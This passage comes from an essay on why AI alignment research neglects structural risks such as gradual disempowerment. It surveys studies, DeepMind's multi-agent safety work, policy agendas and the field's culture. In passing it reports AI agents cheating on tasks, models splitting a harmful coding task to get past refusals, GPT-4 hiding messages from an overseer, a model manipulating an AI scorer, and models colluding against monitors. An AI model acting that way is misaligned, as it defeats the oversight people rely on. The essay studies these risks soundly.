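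In the other study, Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They did not count deferring to the AI as disempowerment in itself, because letting someone else handle a task can be sensible.

Quick feedback can mislead, as when users rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. According to Anthropic, users who appeared to have acted on what Claude told them tended to rate the conversations poorly. The share of conversations that are potentially disempowering is also rising, although this could be due to changes in the models, in who uses them or in what people ask.

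Sharma and colleagues connect these individual cases to gradual disempowerment through competition at work. They expect people to compete first against teams of people and AI assistants, and only later against AI systems working alone. If the teams' work fits human values less well but is chosen because it is cheaper or better, important work will gradually reflect those values less. Researchers could test part of this prediction within weeks by giving the same tasks to mixed teams and to people working without AI, then comparing how fast each group works and which values its work reflects.

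A later project, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), adds separate owners to the experiment. AI agents run competing vending businesses for a simulated year and email the other parties they deal with. Researchers can read the emails to see when and how the agents' messages become misaligned under market pressure, without waiting a real year.

None of these studies measures whether a state still needs its citizens. Statistics on how widely people use AI may not help much, because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, they don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. A programmer whose AI writes all the code may have lost control of the work or may be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and other social science to the statistics.

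Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, suggest a more direct measure, in which governments and other organizations track the people in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If a police operation needed the cooperation of 200 officers in 2026 and only three in 2032, tracking would reveal the change even if no single step looked dramatic.

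They also want organizations to assess whether they could return decisions to people if necessary. Part of that assessment could be quick. A ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week and see which decisions its staff could still make. If the staff struggled, that would be useful evidence long before anyone could tell whether the whole country had passed a point of no return.

Finding that point would be much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up authority. It suggests looking for trends in long-term data, but says researchers first need a clearer definition of gradual disempowerment. Slow feedback is therefore a fair objection to some structural research, especially forecasts about whole societies, but not to the whole subject.

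### If AI does the well-defined work

AI systems are taking over some of the research that alignment researchers find easiest to define. OpenAI tracks this in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimates that in October, AI agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% (reported in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Two months earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company described agents carrying out well-defined tasks while people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

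We might infer that human comparative advantage is moving towards less well-defined problems, including structural ones. If an agent can run Bob's experiments, Bob gives up less by working on a question that nobody has yet turned into an experiment. OpenAI's figures don't establish this, and there are reasons to doubt it.

AI agents may make a researcher's time on alignment more valuable. Suppose a researcher used to run one experiment a day and can now run four by directing agents. Spending a day on structural questions then means giving up four experiments instead of one. This loss shrinks only when agents no longer need much direction, or when extra experiments stop being useful because nobody has time to interpret the results.

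AI also can't always do tasks that are easy to check. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, although engineers can test such code by running it. And even where humans do better than AI, alignment researchers may not be the right people for the work. An economist, for example, may be much better placed to study how taxes affect a government's behaviour.

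AI also reduces the labor that structural research requires. El and Zou used AI models to simulate the audience and to look for misconduct, which would otherwise have required large numbers of people. Alignment researchers already know how to run and check such systems, so they are well suited to working with social scientists on simulations of competing companies or agencies.

How much of the remaining work people will need to do depends partly on whether AI's judgment improves as quickly as its technical skill. In an interview with Forethought, Wei Dai discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AI could soon offer plenty of advice on how to keep governments answerable to their citizens, but people would find it much harder to judge that advice than to check whether a program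 worked.

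## Are structural problems a matter for policy rather than technical research?

Only governments can change taxes or sign treaties, so many technical researchers leave structural risks to people who work on policy. This makes sense if those people exist, understand the technology well enough and have the power to act. These conditions hold for some structural risks, but others also need engineers, and very few people in policy work on gradual disempowerment.

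### Why Google DeepMind left structural risks out

The clearest written case for leaving structural problems to others is Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper. Shah and colleagues point out that structural risk is a much broader category than misuse or misalignment, and that each risk in it often needs its own approach. A better training method might reduce many forms of misalignment at once, but a treaty that ends an arms race won't help people who have lost their jobs. They also consider structural risks much harder for an AI developer to address, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution.

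Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture, and they want wider agreement on standards so that competition doesn't erode safety. They also argue that if alignment research lets developers train a model towards any target, governments can regulate it with standards that nobody could write as exact rules. For example, a law could require an AI system that handles benefit claims to treat people fairly. Without good alignment methods, officials might have to settle for a cruder rule, such as a cap on the share of claims the system refuses.

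Rules about a model's behaviour can prevent only some harms. For example, an AI system that administers benefits could treat every claimant fairly even as the government stopped needing claimants' work and taxes.

Shah and colleagues also say that their categories overlap, and that a plan for a mixed case should usually include measures from each category involved. Suppose a company skips safety tests because a rival is about to launch, and then releases a misaligned model. By their reasoning, a plan to prevent this should deal with the rivalry as well as the model, but their paper covers only the model.

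### What DeepMind did next

404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* described a job at the company studying the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on economics, law and education. In January 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a chief AGI economist, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026).

Its technical researchers also widened their scope. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI might first appear as a network of specialized AI agents that pass tasks to one another. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Together they could do work that none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to align each agent, but think that making the whole network safe is more like governing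 a system than aligning a single AI.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market for agents. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit before risky work and lose it if it misbehaved. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suddenly. Agents that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee for making it harder for others to find what they need. Outside the market, Tomašev and colleagues want legal liability, insurance, and taxes on dangerous accumulations of computing power. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier DeepMind paper written with the University of Toronto, explored how to keep instability among agents from spreading into the human economy.

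This work weakens the argument that a developer can't supply institutions. The rules under which AI agents trade are institutions, and AI companies will write many of them, even though a company like DeepMind can't reform a parliament.

In June 2026 DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for outside research on how large groups of agents behave. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) calls for realistic test environments, research on how agent networks fail, stronger systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents in use. Heaven, in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start*, reports that Rohin Shah, the first author of the April 2025 paper, sees a new class of risk in agents that act without human oversight and follow other agents' instructions. Import AI (2026) reported that when DeepMind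 set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems, some cheated and others tried to counter the cheating.

DeepMind has therefore considerably widened its scope to include interactions between AI agents, which researchers can study in a laboratory. But its call for proposals doesn't mention gradual disempowerment. In September 2026, the company launched the DeepMind Institute as a forum for its own and outside researchers (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute could take up such questions.

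### What a sound hand-off requires

The general argument for leaving structural risk to policy is division of labour. A researcher who is good at finding hidden goals in a model might write a poor tax law, and few legislators could train a model, so both can do more good by sticking to what they know. But this justifies researchers leaving a problem alone only if someone else works on it, has the technical knowledge it requires and can act on what they learn.

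Policy on structural problems needs technical research, because legislators can't close some gaps in the law until somebody with technical skill has found them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to produce vulnerable code with two models. One was highly capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was weaker but less restricted. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time on its own. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking steps to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. If a law had required companies to test each model separately, both might have passed.

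Officials who understand a problem may still be unable to act. Hammond and colleagues note that the people who build and use interacting agents are spread across many countries, that international oversight of AI has been slow, and that open-source agents may be hard to restrict after release. Detecting dangerous group behaviour may also require data that neither outside researchers nor rival developers can see. A government might force companies to share this data, but it would first need to know which data to request.

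### Has anyone in policy taken up the work?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda with about 400 questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which spent many years on technical alignment before turning mainly to policy and public communication. They want to avoid four outcomes: loss of control to misaligned AI, catastrophic misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship.

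Races between companies and countries get plenty of attention. Barnett and Scher write that racing worsens the other risks, and their most important questions include how to reduce it between nations and between American companies. An alignment researcher who leaves the race to policy specialists can therefore point to people working on it.

Doing this is harder for gradual disempowerment, which isn't one of the agenda's four core risks. Barnett and Scher define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of misaligned goals, which excludes a slow loss of influence to obedient systems. That loss might count as lock-in if it became permanent, but their example of lock-in is an authoritarian regime.

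Their preferred policy would still help for a time. They want governments to build the ability to halt advanced AI development worldwide and eventually use it, and they list slower disruption of society as one benefit of a halt. But they say a halt is not a complete strategy, and they rate the risk of harmful lock-in under a halt as medium, compared with low for their other three core risks.

Barnett and Scher also see some of the work as technical. Many of their questions are about monitoring computing power, controlling specialized chips and protecting models from theft, and they consider some projects best suited to AI developers. They add that experts often understand these subjects far better than policymakers do.

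If alignment researchers leave gradual disempowerment to policy researchers, and policy researchers concentrate on misaligned takeover, the work may not get done, even if both groups have good reasons for their choices. A few dozen people study the related problem of power concentration, but they can't cover everything that two much larger fields leave out.

### Would more research solve these problems?

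In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) doubts that recruiting more researchers would solve the existential problems that would remain if developers solved alignment. These post-alignment problems include gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, and moral questions such as how to treat AI systems that might have feelings. Dickens argues that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, research won't solve these problems in time, because researchers can't tell how much progress they are making and philosophers have made little progress on some similar problems in 300 years.

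Failing to solve any one of several problems could also be catastrophic. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five would be about 33%. Research that raised one of those chances to 90% would increase the overall chance to only 37%, whereas a measure that raised all five to 85% would increase it to 44%.

Dickens therefore looks for measures that would help with many problems at once. One is research into which approaches are promising, though its value falls quickly because people eventually have to choose one. Another is to pause advanced AI development until people know how to solve the problems. A third is to build roughly human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and probably pause before superintelligence. The last is to find ways to make a superintelligence solve them. Dickens prefers a pause, but doubts it is achievable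 and isn't sure it would help, since most people don't care about some of the problems.

The commenter calebp replied that if people could solve these problems, human-level AI could too. Dickens anticipates this objection in the essay, and expects AI's philosophical skill to lag behind its technical skill, so superintelligence might arrive before anyone has solved the philosophical problems. Another commenter, Tax Geek, also wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, while having some ideas for reducing inequality and concentrated power. That is a good reason for Tax Geek to keep working on those problems, even if a pause would do more good.

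In a LessWrong discussion of the same essay, one reader thought Dickens's description fit moral error and the philosophy of AI welfare, but that most of the other problems could be solved, largely through governance. The reader thought gradual disempowerment was hard and would require campaigns. Another reader argued that a superintelligence with good values would probably solve the other problems itself. Dickens answered that almost all alignment research aims at obedient AI, which wouldn't solve these problems.

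The comparison with philosophy is weaker for gradual disempowerment than for questions about AI feelings. Governments have changed tax systems and voting rules many times, and research can improve a reform without settling any deep question. A pause would also require research. Barnett and Scher's agenda includes many unanswered questions about how to enforce one, such as how governments could check that nobody is secretly using computing power to break it. An alignment researcher who agreed with Dickens might be well suited to answering some of them.

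### Did researchers draw the boundary in the wrong place?

Some critics think the split between technical and policy problems was a mistake from the start. In 2023 David Krueger argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, he objected that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the disaster, while "misuse" suggests somebody wanted it. He expected something in between, in which people recklessly release dangerous systems because they will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

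Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". One pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers would lead people to think that developers only needed to be more careful, when competition would keep pushing them to take risks.

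Another reader argued that alignment may not be enough but is still necessary, so somebody has to work out how to build AI safely. Krueger replied that it would be easier for countries to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until they could do it safely. A third reader thought that reducing structural risk mainly means understanding which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them. Technical researchers would be essential for the first task, so even if Krueger is right about the causes of AI risk, not all of the work is policy work.

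Krueger had already proposed a broader research programme with Andrew Critch in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Critch and Krueger divide research by how many people and AI systems are involved, from one person using one system to many people using many systems. They question whether work on the one-to-one case is enough and suggest technical research directions for the many-to-many case.

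In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that most failures of "multi-multi alignment", which they attribute to Critch and Krueger, would be structural risks in DeepMind's terminology. So a question that a researcher could have studied as alignment in 2020 was outside the scope of DeepMind's 2025 paper because of how the paper defines misalignment. A narrow definition can help a laboratory focus, but it doesn't mean the excluded questions need less technical work.

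Hammond and colleagues argue for that technical work in more detail. They warn that capable agents, each aligned with its own user, can still produce disastrous results together. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that should compete may collude. They think researchers have neglected these problems partly because few advanced agents interact yet, and partly because making even a single agent safe is still unsolved.

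Collusion also threatens alignment researchers' own methods. Many plans for supervising advanced AI use one model to check another, which fails if the two cooperate against the people relying on them, and legislation can't fix that failure. In one experiment, GPT-4 managed 26% of the time to pass hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing. In another, Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that mentioned ways to manipulate AI systems, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another AI, but never when told that the scorer was human.

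### What an engineer and a legislator can each do

Price collusion shows how policy and technical research complement each other. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices in response to competitors, past prices and the weather. According to a study cited by Hammond and colleagues, profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the software learned to collude, although the evidence comes from margins, not a record of an agreement.

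Software can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 5,000 litres a day. Competition would normally give them a margin of 10 cents a litre, but both now charge enough to make 12.8 cents, so each earns €640 a day instead of €500. If one cuts its margin to 10 cents and takes 3,000 litres of its rival's sales, it earns €800 a day until the rival matches the cut, after which both earn €500. The first station makes an extra €160 if the rival takes a day to respond, but only about €1 if the rival's software responds in ten minutes, so a program that learns from its profits will soon stop cutting prices.

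Both programs do what their owners want, and customers pay more. This doesn't quite meet the strict definition of a structural risk, because one station that insisted on low prices could break the pattern. But replacing one station's software with another profit-seeking program would probably change little.

An engineer could run the two programs in a simulated market and measure how far prices rise above the competitive level. The engineer could also force one program to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates. *Colosseum* (2026) is technical work on auditing groups of AI agents for collusion. The engineer might also design software that doesn't learn to collude, but station owners would have little reason to buy it, because it would cut their profits back to €500 a day. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem in markets for AI agents, where safety checks add cost and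 delay, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones.

A legislator can change what is profitable. Hammond and colleagues point out that existing law may not cover programs that collude without agreement or intent. It may also be unclear whether the station or the software company is liable. The legislator could settle both questions and give a regulator access to data from competing stations. The legislator could also allow only one price change a day, which would restore the €160 reward for cutting prices. But this might make it easier for stations to predict each other's prices, so an engineer should simulate the rule before anyone adopts it.

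| Task | Engineer | Legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm | Measure how far prices rise above the competitive level | Decide what is unlawful and whether intent matters |
| Detect it | Test programs for retaliation and hidden signals | Give the regulator data from competing firms |
| Prevent it | Design software that doesn't learn to collude | Make collusion unprofitable |
| Check the remedy | Simulate the rule before it takes effect | Change the rule if prices stay high |

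Without the engineer's tests, a ban on algorithmic collusion would be hard to enforce. Without the law, few companies would pay for the tests.

### When nobody receives the hand-off

Alignment researchers can reasonably leave the design of unemployment benefits to economists and government ministries, who know the subject much better and have the power to change policy. They can also leave most of the diplomacy needed to slow an AI race to policy specialists, though those specialists will need technical help to check that countries keep their promises. But much of the work on interactions between AI agents requires people who can build and test AI systems, so "this belongs to policy" is a poor reason for technical researchers to ignore it.

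Governments may also not want to address gradual disempowerment. A government can regulate pricing software without giving up any of its own power, but, as Kulveit warned, a state that no longer depends on its citizens may not want to restore that dependence. Researchers who leave the problem to policy would also need to find others outside government with an interest in acting and some power to do so, such as courts, unions, opposition parties and campaigners.

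A researcher who says a structural problem belongs to policy should be able to name a group working on it and the technical help that group needs. If no such group exists, the researcher may still be right to stay in alignment, where their skills may be far more useful. But even if hundreds of researchers each correctly made that choice, the structural problem would still need work. Some could help without changing fields, for instance by spending a few weeks building a test that a regulator needs.

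## How far does the safety community's history explain its priorities?

Researchers can state and defend the arguments about strategy-stealing, timing, feedback and policy. Some critics suspect that many of them inherited their priorities from the small community that founded the field, before they knew these arguments. That history explains well why early researchers concentrated on the goals of a single AI system. It is harder to show that this history also explains why so many still do, because their current arguments would lead to much the same choice.

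### A scenario with one machine

The field's first questions came largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In their best-known scenario, developers build a "seed" AI that can improve its own design. Each improvement helps it find the next, so it may soon be far more capable than any rival. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage".

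*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, lists the premises that make a superintelligent system dangerous. The system could take control of any resources on Earth, including people. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, and many different goals would give it reasons to gather resources. If these premises are right, what happens once the system exists depends almost entirely on its goals, and elections, courts and markets matter very little. Before then, those institutions matter only because they affect who builds the system and how carefully. The Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014) compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves.

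A later chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a world of many competing AI systems in which cheap machine labour pushes wages below what people need to live on. So the field's most influential book contained a structural scenario from the start, but researchers focused much more on the scenario with a single AI system.

MIRI's early research agenda dealt with aligning one agent with one person or group. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Critch (2021) calls this a sensible place to begin, since mathematicians learn to start with the simplest example that isn't trivial. But Critch suspects that MIRI's supporters clung to this framing because they were busy defending MIRI. Around 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worries about advanced AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. Arguing that AI could be dangerous at all seemed more urgent than asking how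 people who disagreed would share control of it.

Several researchers later dropped the assumption that one system would dominate, with different effects on their work. Around 2015, Critch began to think that conflicts between many people and systems would affect existential risk, and he later argued for research on them. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind turned to designing markets for networks of agents. Paul Christiano told Critch that he mostly disagreed with the prediction of an unusually "unipolar" world, but he wanted alignment to remain a separate project with substantial investment. His work on strategy-stealing suggests why, since people competing in a world of many AI systems would need some on their side.

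A researcher can therefore put alignment first without believing that a single system will dominate. But giving up that belief should shift the researcher's priorities somewhat, even if alignment still comes first. Suppose someone once thought it 90% likely that one system would dominate and now thinks it 40% likely. The chance of several powerful systems has then risen from 10% to 60%. If work on how such systems compete helps only in that case, its expected value has risen sixfold.

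In the 2020 survey, most respondents were less convinced of the *Superintelligence* scenario than when they entered the field, though it had still received the most scrutiny. This is some of the better evidence that a scenario can keep getting attention after researchers lose confidence in it. It isn't conclusive, because a method for detecting hostile goals is useful whether there is one hostile system or many.

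Experiments may also help keep the original scenario prominent. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study of the field, examines how technical researchers make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible, for example by reproducing them on a small scale or stress-testing models. Newcomers can copy and extend these experiments. There are far fewer experiments on structural risks, although El and Zou's experiment with simulated sellers is a start.

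### Did rationalists learn to avoid politics?

Many early alignment researchers belonged to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing about how to think clearly. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that once people know which side they are on in a political debate, they feel obliged to support every argument for it. He therefore advised anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics. He criticized a standard AI puzzle, which asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, because it could annoy Republican students and distract everyone from the logic.

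Yudkowsky added that he didn't want people to be apolitical and that politics was an important subject to think about rationally. The essay therefore doesn't justify ignoring structural risk, but Critch thinks it had unintended effects. In his view, people who doubted that they could stay level-headed avoided politics, and so never got better at thinking about it. The community may also have attracted people who already disliked the subject. At least five members whom Critch respected had admitted that they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

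Critch also says that influential rationalists for a time deliberately avoided discussing competition over AI, because they feared that companies and governments would start fighting over whose values it would serve. Critch sometimes did the same. Yudkowsky later recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever someone asked whom a "friendly" AI would be friendly to. By 2021, Critch saw no point in this policy, whatever its merits when few people were thinking about advanced AI, because states and large companies were already competing.

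A third influence was irritation. When Critch, as a graduate student in the early 2010s, said that AI might threaten everyone's survival, other students would ask who got to decide how safe it should be. To Critch they seemed to be changing the subject, and Critch learned to resist such questions. Years later, Critch met the same resistance when raising them with other people worried about existential risk.

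Christiano thought Critch had conflated studying how conflict stops people from getting what they all want with trying to shift power from one group to another. In his view, the alignment community did a lot of the first and avoided the second, partly because he and others preferred projects that benefit everyone. He roughly estimated that 10–20% of the community's work concerned interactions between several AI systems, compared with less than 2% of the 2020 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also said arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did.

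Critch accepted that the community did better than the average AI researcher, but considered that too easy a comparison. Critch thought that the future would depend on people very skilled at gaining and using power, and that the community looked down on those skills.

Addressing gradual disempowerment requires both kinds of work that Christiano distinguishes. Almost anyone could welcome an analysis of how citizens might lose their economic leverage. But a tax on AI companies takes money from their owners, and a limit on automated policing takes power from a government. If researchers are averse to politics, we should therefore expect them to write many papers about how people might lose influence but few proposals about who should give some up.

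The aversion to politics seems to have weakened. LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, has carried criticism of the norm since at least 2012, and readers there rated Critch's post highly. Later posts that cite *Politics is the Mind-Killer* include one from August 2025 called "Politics is an EA blindspot" and one from December 2025 about forming a political coalition. The forum also hosts *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a guide to a political subject. The field leaders surveyed in 2026 wanted more advocacy and policy work. The old taboo may help explain why structural research started late, but it poorly explains why there is so little now.

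### A ranking that can push both ways

The field also inherited a way of choosing problems from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and multiply the three to estimate how much good an extra person or dollar would do. This method rests on an explicit argument as well as custom, and researchers can apply it well or badly.

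Ranking problems by importance can count against structural work. Extinction would rule out all future generations, while the milder version of gradual disempowerment scores far lower unless the scorer considers losing influence a catastrophe in itself. Rankings also suit problems that can be listed separately, and a race between companies may make five other problems worse without appearing on the list.

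A problem that few people have tried to solve can look intractable, which can also count against working on it. Critch recalls that people used to ask MIRI what a solution to alignment would look like and, when MIRI had none, concluded that alignment wasn't a real problem. Critch thought that research on getting AI systems to cooperate was in a similar position in 2021.

Neglectedness was once a reason to work on alignment, because hardly anyone did, but that reason should weaken as the field grows. The number of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If each doubling of researchers produces the same amount of progress, a newcomer in 2025 could expect to add about half as much as one in 2022. Researchers who joined because alignment was neglected, and who still give that as a reason, should reassess how much weight it deserves.

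At least one of the leaders surveyed in 2026 reasoned this way. The culture therefore has a rule for correcting its priorities. The rule works less well for people who adopt a ranking from a careers adviser or a friend, because they also adopt someone else's guess about tractability and may not notice when it becomes outdated.

### How the community passes on its ideas

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community grows and sustains itself. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the community's forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company.

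Ahmed and colleagues examined four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas: web forums together with career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Some of these may suit certain risks better than others. A forecasting question needs a date and a clear answer, so it is easier to write one about when AI will pass a test than about whether governments still depend on their citizens. Prize judges likewise need entries they can compare. But the forums have hosted much of the debate about structural risk, including Critch's production web and the responses to Kulveit's paper.

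In Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed explained what prompted the study. In 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was giving the community a lot of money, Ahmed wanted to see how a small, close-knit group might gain influence outside its circle. Ahmed had also often met people who said they didn't agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community. Such people may stay in the field because of friendship, but we can't infer from the remark which risks they work on.

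Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and didn't compare it with another, which limits how well their study can explain the community's priorities. Forums, career advice and prizes might influence researchers just as much in a field with very different priorities. The paper also appeared in a journal issue that the editors had planned around criticism of power in AI, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. One editor called the process supportive and said that earlier reviewers had discouraged the contributors from criticizing the community. Few of the reviewers are likely to have argued the community's side, though that doesn't make the paper's observations wrong.

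In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) draws on the study to argue that describing AI as a threat to all humanity hides political trade-offs. Restricting China's access to advanced chips can then look like a safety measure, because it limits who can build dangerous systems. But it may also increase tension between China and the United States, and so could raise existential risk as much as lower it. Someone who thinks only about the AI systems could easily overlook this. Many alignment researchers do worry about races, however, so Wang's criticism applies better to some policy arguments than to the field as a whole.

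### What counts as AI safety?

The way a field is defined can also marginalize a subject. Most researchers would probably agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that many of them use narrower definitions in practice. One limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems, which sidelines bias, privacy and economic harm. Another treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes many governance proposals and much of the field's founding theory.

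Gradual disempowerment fits the first definition reasonably well, since people who use that definition mention the permanent disempowerment of humanity as one of the catastrophes. It fits the second badly if "engineering" means testing and repairing a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad definition, which would include work on private concentrations of power and on damage to democracy. But they also say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so even their preferred definition might not cover a public that is comfortable and healthy but has no power.

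The evidence consists mainly of papers, mission statements and introductions to the field. These show how people describe AI safety, but not how often researchers dropped projects on structural risk because the work didn't seem to count as AI safety.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a related division between AI safety and AI ethics research. Ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination and pay more attention to institutions and to who holds power. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. About 45% were purely about safety, 46% were purely about ethics, and under 10% covered both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisier sign of contact between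 the fields.

They report that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent if this figure covers only authors who had published purely on one side. That would exclude the 51% of the network's 4,564 authors who had mixed records, including many of the people most likely to collaborate with the other community. The separation is still real, because only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one community if authors on the two sides had chosen partners at random.

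Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two communities depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration probably arises because prolific authors connect any research network. A better sign of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

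The study doesn't measure interest in structural risk. Its safety keywords include "loss of control" and "power-seeking", so it might well class a paper on gradual disempowerment as safety research. The study does suggest that alignment researchers seldom work with people who have spent years studying how technology changes institutions. Alignment researchers may still read those people's work, but a map of co-authors can't show that.

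Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers' complaint that engineers struggle to turn a call for "justice" into a change to a model. Researchers who dismiss ethics for this reason may be just as impatient with a call to keep governments dependent on their citizens.

### The costs and benefits of a closed circle

Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field cut itself off. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their colleagues are often their friends and sometimes their partners. They share work on preprint sites and forums instead of waiting for journals, and much of their funding comes from donors linked to effective altruism. Transformer discloses that it also has such a funder. The article warns that in these conditions groupthink can pass for truth and a few ideas can come to dominate research.

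A preliminary count in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives some support to the worry that alignment research gets too little outside scrutiny. None of the ten alignment papers in the sample cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person classified the papers, and the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The count is also limited to technical claims, so it can't show whether anyone checked the assumptions behind the choice of subject.

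Readers objected that the article exaggerated. One told Transformer that most participants in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, publish at a main conference, and that the criticism applies much less to governance research. Tech Policy Press's *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* describes members from many countries and disciplines. The field wasn't entirely responsible for its isolation. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

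At most, insularity helps explain why a group keeps the ideas it started with. It can't explain on its own why the field chose its subject, because a closed group might just as easily fixate on gradual disempowerment and neglect everything else.

Closed circles also have advantages. People who know one another can form a team without months of vetting, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A young field also needs some shared assumptions. If every newcomer reopened the questions of whether AI could be dangerous and what "aligned" meant, researchers would never get to running experiments.

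### What would culture predict?

The arguments for putting alignment first are no weaker because researchers learned them from persuasive books or from rationalists. But this history does affect how much an outsider should infer from the field's agreement. If a hundred researchers read the same books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion independently, because they are closer to repeating a few people's judgments.

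To show that culture affects priorities, critics need a pattern that the explicit arguments don't predict. Greater concern about human takeover than about gradual disempowerment isn't such a pattern, because culture and the explicit arguments could each explain it. People who learned about AI risk through Bostrom's scenario might find coups easier to worry about, since a dictator with an obedient AI fits that scenario with a person in place of the machine, while a slow loss of influence has no villain and no decisive moment. But a researcher who cares only about timing would also put coups first.

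Difficulty is another rival explanation. One reader of Critch's post argued that researchers in almost every field study simple interactions before complicated ones, and that "it is harder so fewer people do it" was a sufficient explanation. The reader's example was weak because it contrasted the Prisoner's Dilemma with the Stag Hunt, which are both standard two-player games. The general point is sound, though the same reader thought the community had become somewhat too attached to starting with the simplest case.

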